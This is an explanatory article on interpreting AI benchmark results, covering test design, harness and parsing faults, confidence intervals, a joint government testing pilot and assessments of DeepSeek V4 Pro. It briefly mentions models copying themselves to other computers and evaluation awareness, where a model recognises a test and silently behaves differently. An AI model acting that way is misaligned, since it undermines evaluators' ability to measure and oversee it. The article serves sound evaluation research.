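# Reading AI evaluation results when many organisations test for different purposes

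## Who tests AI systems, why, and what a test result contains

An AI evaluation is a planned test meant to support a stated claim about an AI system. Most evaluations today concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, and the models can answer questions, write software, read images and, with the right tools, work through long tasks alone. The most common kind of evaluation uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers can apply to many models. Some testers instead run trials with human users, or use red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

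The companies that build AI models test them, as do government institutes, private benchmarking firms, universities and nonprofits. These organisations ask different questions, use different methods and publish different amounts of detail, so one model can have several scores that seem to conflict, or a single score that nobody else has checked. They may also use the same term differently. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, notes that developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" to mean a check on whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses use it to mean a check on whether the system can take over a task in their own organisation.

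### Evaluators and the decisions they serve

The evaluator is whoever runs the test. A developer testing its own model is a first-party evaluator, and a tester independent of the developer is a third-party evaluator. How independent a third-party evaluator is depends on who pays for the test and who grants access to the model.

Most publicly reported AI tests are first-party, meaning that developers run them on their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, and classes 68% of them as internal. Developers run such tests mainly to decide whether a model is good enough and safe enough to release, and with which safeguards. They also test during training, to see which changes help. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a test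 which has guided training is useless for demonstrating the ability afterwards, because the developer has in effect coached the model for it.

Government institutes test AI systems to provide evidence for regulation and to inform the state's own view of the risks. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and refers to technical evaluation as the way to establish whether a model has them. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), addresses third-party evaluators. Governments can also run tests that a company could not credibly run on itself. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (July 2026) that the US standards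 agency NIST had begun to score models on data that their developers cannot see. A test whose questions are hidden from both developers and the public is called a held-out test.

Commercial benchmarkers run one set of tests on many models and publish or sell the comparison. Their readers are mostly buyers who need to know which model does the job at an acceptable price. A ranking can shorten the list, but a buyer still needs to try the system in the setting where it will be used, as Singapore AISI argues in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*. For example, a firm that screens job applications might care most about never missing a strong candidate, or about filtering out weak ones, and a general score does not measure these separately.

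Academics usually test to understand how models behave or to improve methods of measurement. Nonprofits often test to warn of dangers, so they look for worst cases, such as a model helping with a cyberattack or copying itself to another computer. A single confirmed case is useful evidence for a warning, but Burden and colleagues stress that finding no dangerous behaviour does not prove a system safe.

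These roles overlap, and a result produced for one decision is often used for another. France's national evaluation institute therefore advises testers to establish first what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step (summarised in UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The same questions are equally useful to people reading the results.

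### What lies behind "the model scores 83%"

Suppose a company announces that its new model "scores 83%" in science. Like every benchmark figure, that number depends on choices people made at each stage of producing it, and a different choice at any stage could have changed it.

A test starts with a construct, the ability or behaviour it is meant to measure. "Science" might mean recalling textbook facts or reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Construct validity is how far a test measures the construct it claims to measure. NAAIMES warns that evaluators who want automatic grading drift towards testing abilities that a machine can score easily, instead of the ability they cared about.

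The next part of a test is its set of questions, say 100 of them. Their mix of subjects, difficulty, language and date all matter. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the industry ministry's website, gives the example of "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?", whose correct answer changes over time. If the questions were public before the developer trained the model, the model may have learned the answers. Having test material in the training data is called contamination, and the main defence against it is a held-out test.

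Evaluators may also select questions for a purpose. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, collects 544 questions that most people find easy, and includes a question only if at least one model had already failed it at least once. Scores on such a set describe performance on known weak spots, not how often a model fails on everyday requests.

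Then the evaluator has to get the model to perform at its best, or as it typically would. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, settings and budget. For tasks with many steps, it includes the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act as an agent. One setting, reasoning effort, controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Its effect can be very large or close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered every question correctly in 35.3% of the small question groups in Humanity's First Exam at low effort and in 67.6% at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at very high effort, a difference within the noise.

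Giving every model the same prompts and settings looks fair, but a prompt that suits one model badly gives little information about what that model can do. NAAIMES accepts either shared or model-specific prompts and settings, depending on the purpose, provided that the grading is the same for all models. It also tells evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because tuning on the final test can inflate the score. These choices heavily affect comparability, which is whether two evaluators' methods were similar enough for a difference in their scores to mean something.

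The harness is the software that sends questions to a model, collects its answers and scores them. It can cut off a long answer before the conclusion, or mark a correct one wrong because its format is unexpected. Errors can also come from the company hosting the model, which may run a compressed version of it. Results can differ between runs even when nothing has gone wrong. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists random sampling of words, small irregularities in hardware and changes in the test environment among the causes.

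The scoring rule turns each answer into a mark. Multiple-choice answers need only be compared with the key. Free-form answers usually go to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, advise against using a judge from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour output like their own. Humanity's First Exam goes against this advice by using a Gemini model to judge both Gemini and its rivals. When a rival company's model checked answers marked wrong, only 3% looked correct or defensible, so the judge seldom failed a good answer. The check did not cover answers marked right, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that grading with one model family could subtly bias the results towards its maker's models.

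Evaluators also need a rule for scoring refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time on that exam, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. If they had counted refusals, cut-off answers and software errors as correct, the model's consistency score would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%.

The last stage is averaging. A plain mean gives every question the same weight, so the result depends on the mix of questions. In Humanity's First Exam, 58% of the questions include an image, and the nine best models did worse on those (64% to 89% on the strict measure) than on text-only questions (83% to 97%). With fewer image questions, the same models would have had higher averages. The one number in our invented company's announcement is also the result of all these stages.

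### Coverage, accuracy and interpretation

A reader of that announcement has to ask about coverage, accuracy and interpretation separately, because a good answer about one is not evidence about the others.

Coverage is which models, abilities, risks, languages and settings testers have examined, and how many parties have tested them. The 83% result covers science questions, perhaps only in English and without tools. It doesn't show whether the model can find security flaws or give sound advice in Swahili. The developer may also be the only party that has produced this figure.

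A test result is accurate if its number is right for the test as described. A bug in the harness or an unreliable judge model can make the number wrong. Chance adds uncertainty even when everything works.

Interpretation is the step from the number to a claim about the world. It depends on construct validity and on external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the test conditions. It needs a question of its own because, when a test is contaminated, the count of 83 correct answers can be accurate and still be useless as evidence about new questions. A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If the model then behaves differently, the result may not carry over to ordinary use. NAAIMES cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

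### The role of chance in 83 out of 100

A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might have got 79 or 88 on another hundred of the same kind. The usual way to express this is a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with a score, given the limited number of questions or runs. ISED puts the 95% confidence interval for 83 out of 100 at 74% to 89%, without showing the calculation. The Wilson score interval, one of the methods that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for small tests, reproduces those figures:

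limits = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.83), n is the number of questions (100) and z is a constant, 1.96 for a 95% interval. The limits are 74.5% and 89.1%. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeatedly drew a fresh set of 100 questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate on questions of that kind.

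Many evaluators use a shorter formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 75.6% to 90.4%. With thousands of questions, the two formulas give nearly the same interval, but on small tests the shorter one gives intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known success rates and found that, with 100 questions, the shorter formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the true success rate is still uncertain.

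All this assumes that the reader cares about similar questions and not just these hundred. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions ended up in the set. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the wider population. Neither interval accounts for contamination or a badly chosen construct.

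Now a second model scores 87 on the same hundred questions. Its interval is 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first, and ISED concludes that there may be no statistical reason to believe that one model is better. For this pair that is correct. As a general rule, though, overlap is only a rough guide, because it amounts to adding the two uncertainties together in full. It is unlikely that chance pushed one score far down and the other far up at the same time. The better method is to calculate an interval for the difference itself, using the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance. For two separate samples the formula is:

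standard error of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

The two scores of 83 and 87 have standard errors of about 3.8 and 3.4 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.0 points. The 95% interval for the 4-point lead runs from −6 to +14, so neither model is clearly better. Checking whether the two models' own intervals overlap can miss a real difference. If the second model had scored 94, its interval (88% to 97%) would still have overlapped with the first model's, but the interval for the 11-point lead would have run from about 2 to 20, which excludes zero.

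When both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is sharper still. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and analysing those differences. Some questions are easy for both models and some defeat both, and neither sort helps to show which model is better. Pairing removes that shared variation:

paired standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

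The term r is the correlation between the two models' marks. The more the models tend to score high and low on the same questions, the smaller the error.

On 400 questions, the same percentages would mean 332 correct answers against 348. If the results are treated as separate samples, the interval for the 4-point lead runs from about −1 to +9. But the question-by-question record might show that both models succeeded or both failed on 360 questions, while only the stronger model solved 28 and only the weaker one solved 12. The paired interval would then be roughly 1 to 7 points, and the lead would look real. With 100 questions, even pairing can't establish that a 4-point lead is real. In the most favourable case, the better model solved everything the other did plus four more, but if two equally good models disagreed on four questions, there would be a one in eight chance that the same model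 solved all four.

A reader can do the paired calculation only if the evaluator publishes either the results for each question or the correlation between the models' scores, and many publish only the averages. The standard error needs a further correction when questions come in related groups. On the reading test DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

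### How the scoring rule changes the message

Models can have the same average score on two tasks but behave quite differently on them. NIST describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from an older benchmark, reading simple tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. Across repeated tries at the same question, the models were more consistent on the table questions than on the logic questions. That difference may matter more than the average to someone who plans to leave a model unsupervised.

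Humanity's First Exam measures this consistency directly. Kelly and colleagues grouped its 544 questions into 136 families of four, each containing an original and three close variants with new names, reordered clauses or an altered picture. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

The single-try score is the share of correct answers. The strict score for a family is the estimated chance that a model gets all four questions right on four tries each. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The family's strict score is the product of its four questions' values. Six correct answers give a value of 1, five give one third, and three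 or fewer give zero. One wrong answer among the 24 in a family therefore lowers its single-try score to 96% and its strict score to 33%.

| Model | Single try | One question, four tries all correct | Whole family, sixteen answers all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
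| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, ranked 12th) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% under the strict rule, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 trails the leader by 6.6 points on the first measure and by 29.4 on the second, though both are calculated from the same answers. Someone who reads and checks each reply can reasonably go by the single-try score, while a company that wants a process to run unattended has more use for the strict one. The researchers chose the threshold of sixteen, and a threshold of four or a hundred would have produced different gaps.

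The strict score is also easy to misread. Rojas (2026) wrote in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still gets "roughly one in thirteen easy questions" wrong. One in thirteen is the model's failure rate for whole families of questions, and a family fails if any one of its sixteen answers is wrong. The model got about one in 45 single answers wrong, on questions chosen because models had trouble with them.

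The results also do not show that people are more reliable than these models. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question without calculators or other aids. On the questions they kept, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the leading models. The human volunteers did not answer the variants or repeat any question, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 86%.

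## Three government institutes run the same tests on one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download and run, on the same public benchmarks and then compared their scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now called NAAIMES, published the results in *A Pilot Testing Exercise* during its first meeting, in San Francisco.

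The scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do. Even at the time, the institutes thought two of their tests were probably saturated, meaning strong models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them. They used these tests anyway because they wanted to learn how to test together. The pilot is still useful because the teams published their disagreements and traced one to its cause.

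| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | Prompting on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

### A fault on the mathematics test

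GSM8K is a set of school word problems whose answers are numbers. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's replies together, and found that the differences came from answer parsing and token limits. After the teams fixed their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

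Parsing is the step in which the harness picks the final answer out of the model's text. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a token limit caps the length of a reply. Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays of 12 and selling 50. The model replies, "6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 50 = 22. So 22 of the 72 rolls are left." A parser that takes either the last number in the reply or the first number after an equals sign will record 72, and the harness will mark a correct reply wrong. If the token limit ends the reply after the first step, the right answer never appears.

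The pilot's report gives neither the token limits nor the parsing rules, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. Later experiments show that either could have lowered Singapore's score by six points. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and changed only the token limit. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.55%, and 59.2% of its replies hit the limit. With 512 tokens it scored 92.04%, and with 1,024 it scored 93.18%, with almost every reply complete. Raising the limit to 4,096 didn't improve the score, since the average reply needed only about 290 tokens.

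Verma also scored a single set of replies with three parsers. The parser that took the last number gave a score of 90.37%, and one that accepted only a number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser parser that searched for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, partly because it picked up intermediate steps like the 72 above.

Such faults still occur with much newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that limited replies to five tokens. The cloud service running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The harness then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

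Anyone would question a score of 0.3% for a leading model. Singapore's 89.9% was more likely to mislead because it looked plausible, and it stood out only when compared with the other teams' higher scores. If all three institutes had used the same faulty harness, they would have agreed on a wrong number.

The corrected scores still differ slightly. The ± figures match one standard error on 1,319 questions, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. If we treat the UK and US results as separate samples, the interval for their 1.6-point difference runs from about 0 to 3.2 points, so the difference is borderline significant. A paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval. The UK team did not use the same worked examples as the other two teams, which may explain some of the difference, but the pilot did not test this.

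### Three valid scores on the reading test

SQuAD2.0 gives a model a passage and a question about it. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should say so, which is why the institutes used the test to check for invented answers. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference answer) and recall (the share of words in the reference answer that the model gave):

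F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "cold spring rain". A model that replies with exactly those words scores 1. If it replies "The crops failed because of cold spring rain", its recall is still perfect, but three of its seven words match (the scorer ignores "the"), so its precision is 3/7 and its F1 is 0.60, even though the answer is just as correct. On a question with no answer, the model gets full marks for declining and zero otherwise. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

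The institutes' scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, a far wider spread than chance could explain. The teams had deliberately varied their prompts to see what difference it made, and this time there was no error to correct. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions and did not ask for written reasoning. The American institute asked for written reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving its prompt for this test.

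The American prompt differed from the British one in several ways, so the results do not show which of these changes helped most. They also don't show that the American prompt improved the model's reading comprehension. If the detailed instructions asked for short answers, for example, they could have raised F1 just by removing extra words.

The British score is the best guide for someone who plans to ask plain questions, and the American score is closer to what the model can do after some work on the prompt. None of the three scores is the true one, and their average, 77.8, does not describe any way of using the model. The institutes considered reporting the whole range of scores across prompting strategies to describe the model more fully.

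The third benchmark, MMMLU, covers general knowledge in fourteen languages, and only the US ran it. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US prompts used English examples of reasoning for every language. The network's members thought examples in each language might help, so some of the gap may come from the prompts. The network has since run further joint tests, including the one on AI agents described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

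### How to tell a fault from a different question

The two gaps in the pilot need different responses. A gap is a fault if at least one harness failed to measure what its own team set out to measure. Singapore's team wanted to know how many problems the model could solve, but its harness counted some solved problems as failures, so that score should be corrected. If each harness worked as intended but the teams asked different things of the model, both scores can be kept, and readers need to know what each one measures.

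A score can only be judged against a stated purpose, because the same setting can be a fault in one test and a deliberate choice in another. Verma's 51.55% is a very poor estimate of Qwen3-8B's mathematical ability, but it is an accurate forecast for a service that cuts off every reply at 256 tokens.

The distinction fits the rule in NAAIMES's guidance that evaluators may vary prompts and settings with the purpose of a test but must score answers the same way, since otherwise they are comparing graders. Under this rule, the institutes could use different reading prompts but should have used the same parser on the mathematics test. Token limits are harder to classify because they are a setting, which evaluators may vary, but a limit that cuts off answers will distort the score even if the parser is perfect.

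Scoring every model the same way also does not guarantee fairness. Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models that included 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Every model had to end its answer with the same sentence, and one parser checked them all. The parser missed correct answers in other formats and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that rescoring all 3,751 models with a better parser raised the average score by 4.66 points. Scores for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old parser could not read. The old scores would have been reasonable as a test of whether models follow formatting instructions, but as a test of mathematics they were much more unfair to some models than to others.

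Sometimes several scoring methods are defensible, and the choice between them determines which model scores higher. For multiple-choice questions, the harness can either let the model write a reply and look for the chosen letter, or skip the reply and check which option the model assigns the highest probability. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with the first method and 86.6% with the second, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with the first and 59.2% with the second. Two evaluators could each apply one method identically to both models, as NAAIMES recommends, and still reach opposite conclusions about which model is better because they chose different methods. Berriche and colleagues do not consider either method better in general.

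### Different harnesses for the same benchmark

Public benchmarks often have several harnesses, written by different groups. A well-known case from 2023 concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on Hugging Face's ranking than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three harnesses on the same questions:

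| Model | Original harness | HELM (Stanford) | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original MMLU harness checked which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability. HELM required the model to produce the correct letter, so a model got no credit if its most probable output was an unrelated word. The ranking used the harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed in small ways, such as whether they named the subject.

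No fixed correction can convert one column into another. The EleutherAI harness scored LLaMA 65B about 15 points lower than the other two harnesses did, which put it behind Falcon 40B. It scored GPT-NeoX about 7 points higher than the other two, whose scores for that model were close to the 25% expected from guessing. All three harnesses worked as intended. The mistake was to compare scores from different harnesses because they were all labelled "MMLU". Volunteers later changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original.

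Other differences between MMLU harnesses are simply faults. Verma scored another model, Qwen3-14B, in four ways, and three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, worse than guessing, because the harness looked for the answer letter where the model did not reliably put it. A similar comparison on Mistral-7B showed a gap of only 1.6 points, so testing a harness on one model does not show that it will work on another.

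Even the formula for a score can vary between harnesses. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The harness adds up the model's loss, a penalty for each piece of text that the model predicted poorly, and then averages it:

perplexity = e^(total loss ÷ N)

Here e is about 2.718, and N can be the number of tokens or words. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same total loss gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who measured a compressed version of the model per word and compared it with the published per-token figure would wrongly conclude that compression had made the model much worse.

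The choice between measuring perplexity per token and per word also affects comparisons between models, because models split text into tokens differently. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is about half of OPT-6.7B's per token (5.47 against 10.86), but 72% of OPT-6.7B's per word (8.79 against 12.29).

All of these tests ask for a single reply to each question. With agents, the scaffold adds a further set of choices.

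### Rerunning published tests

Batzner and colleagues also examined whether others can reproduce published scores. They reran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks and used a shared data format to compare the new scores with the official ones question by question. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the results as matching well overall. The mismatches had several causes.

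On one benchmark, models judge whether two product listings describe the same item. The official test and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions were the same. HELM picks its questions at random from a list, using a fixed seed so the choice can be repeated. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the list in a different order, so the same seed picked different questions. Anyone who matched the results by question number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

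In the official records, Pythia scored zero on every question of a reasoning benchmark. Its replies began with a line break, and HELM was set to stop at the first line break, so the harness saved only empty replies. In the rerun, which used different software to run the model, Pythia produced real answers and got some of them right, so the official zeros were a fault of the test setup. Berriche and colleagues found the same kind of stopping rule in a 2026 benchmark, where it cut off Qwen3.6 before it gave any answer. Removing the rule and letting the model finish its reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.

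A third mismatch was mostly due to chance. On a test of factual knowledge, the official and repeated scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The test setup deliberately adds randomness to the model's choice of words, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs under the same conditions agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p were 96% for every question, the runs would agree about 92% of the time.

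Some smaller differences remained, mainly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspected that the software used to run the models caused them, but could not separate its effect from other possible causes, such as numerical precision.

Such software can have a large effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with six different programs, keeping the prompts, settings and hardware the same. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on GSM8K, depending on the program. Some of the variation came from default settings that testers can correct, and some from tiny rounding differences that can change one word and then everything after it. For three of the five models, however, GSM8K scores varied by no more than 0.4 points across programs. A tester who finds that the software has little effect on one model therefore can't assume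 the same for another.

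## How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro? Three answers to one question

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Three sources gave different answers on how far it trailed the best American models. Unlike the institutes in the 2024 pilot, which got different scores on the same benchmarks, the evaluators disagreed mainly because they had chosen different benchmarks.

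The benchmark scores in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US agency NIST, ran its own tests and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI's chart also seemed to show the gap growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted that chart with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap between American and Chinese models had stayed roughly constant.

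### What "months behind" means

Evaluators express a lag in months by finding the American model that performed about as well as V4 and counting how much earlier it came out. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, calls this the backward-looking gap. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores in January 2025, so the gap was 4.3 months. A forward-looking gap would be the time until a Chinese model matches today's best American one, which nobody can measure yet. "Eight months behind" is therefore not a forecast that DeepSeek will catch up in eight months.

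The Artificial Analysis result is about the trend in the gap, which could stay constant at either of the estimated lengths, two months or eight. The firm's Intelligence Index combines about ten tests into one score. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese developers can keep up on such an index as long as they can build or buy training tasks that resemble its tests. The gap might therefore be growing on other work even if it is steady on the index.

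The claim that the gap was widening comes from reading the trend lines in CAISI's chart. CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. The gap in points can also widen while the gap in months stays the same, if the leaders start improving faster.

### How CAISI tested V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains. It committed to the set in advance, so it could not choose benchmarks after seeing which ones made V4 look weak. It ran the downloaded model on cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends.

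| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (imputed) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
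| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Estimated ability, in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 hard hacking challenges. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles off the public internet, but calls this set "semi-private" because some outside companies may have seen the puzzles while running tests.

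On the software and hacking tasks, CAISI ran every model as an agent with the same simple scaffold. It allowed each model one million weighted tokens per task on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, where CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

### How the scores become one ability estimate

CAISI combined these results with an approach based on item response theory, a family of statistical models from school testing. Examiners use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The simplest version of the theory, which CAISI chose, has one formula:

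p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures. For its chart, CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

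The formula becomes easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that 200 points triple the odds:

ratio of the odds = 3^(difference in points ÷ 200)

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of success are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, so GPT-5.5's probability of success is 12.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%. The same 460 points can therefore mean a difference of 48 percentage points or only 9, depending on the task.

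Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 199 points, which triples the odds. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for that lead is roughly 160 to 238 points, so V4 was clearly weaker on CAISI's tests than Opus 4.6, which it had matched in DeepSeek's results.

V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, is much less certain. The difference is 51 points, with an uncertainty of √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points, under the same assumption, so the interval runs from −3 to 105 and just includes zero. Both abilities come from the same fitted model and mostly the same tasks, so their errors may be correlated. A positive correlation would make the interval narrower.

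CAISI's results table leaves out GPT-5, the model behind the eight-month figure. If GPT-5's ability is close to V4's 800 points, the American frontier rose about 460 points in eight months, or 58 points a month. At that rate, V4's margin of ±28 points equals about half a month, which is too small to explain the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures. The margin does not cover the effect of choosing other benchmarks.

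Another weakness of V4's hacking score is that CAISI ran only a subset of the 285 challenges and used the statistical model to estimate (or "impute") the full score. Suppose V4 solved half of the medium-difficulty tasks it tried. The model would predict a 25% success rate on tasks 200 points harder and 75% on tasks 200 points easier, and CAISI averages such predictions to get the benchmark score. This is reasonable if V4's successes and failures follow the usual order of difficulty, but the estimate can be wrong if V4 is unusually weak or strong on some of the tasks CAISI didn't run. CAISI does not say how many it ran.

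### Accurate scores from a favourable selection

Nothing in CAISI's report suggests that DeepSeek published false scores. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it had set V4 up correctly, and reproduced DeepSeek's result.

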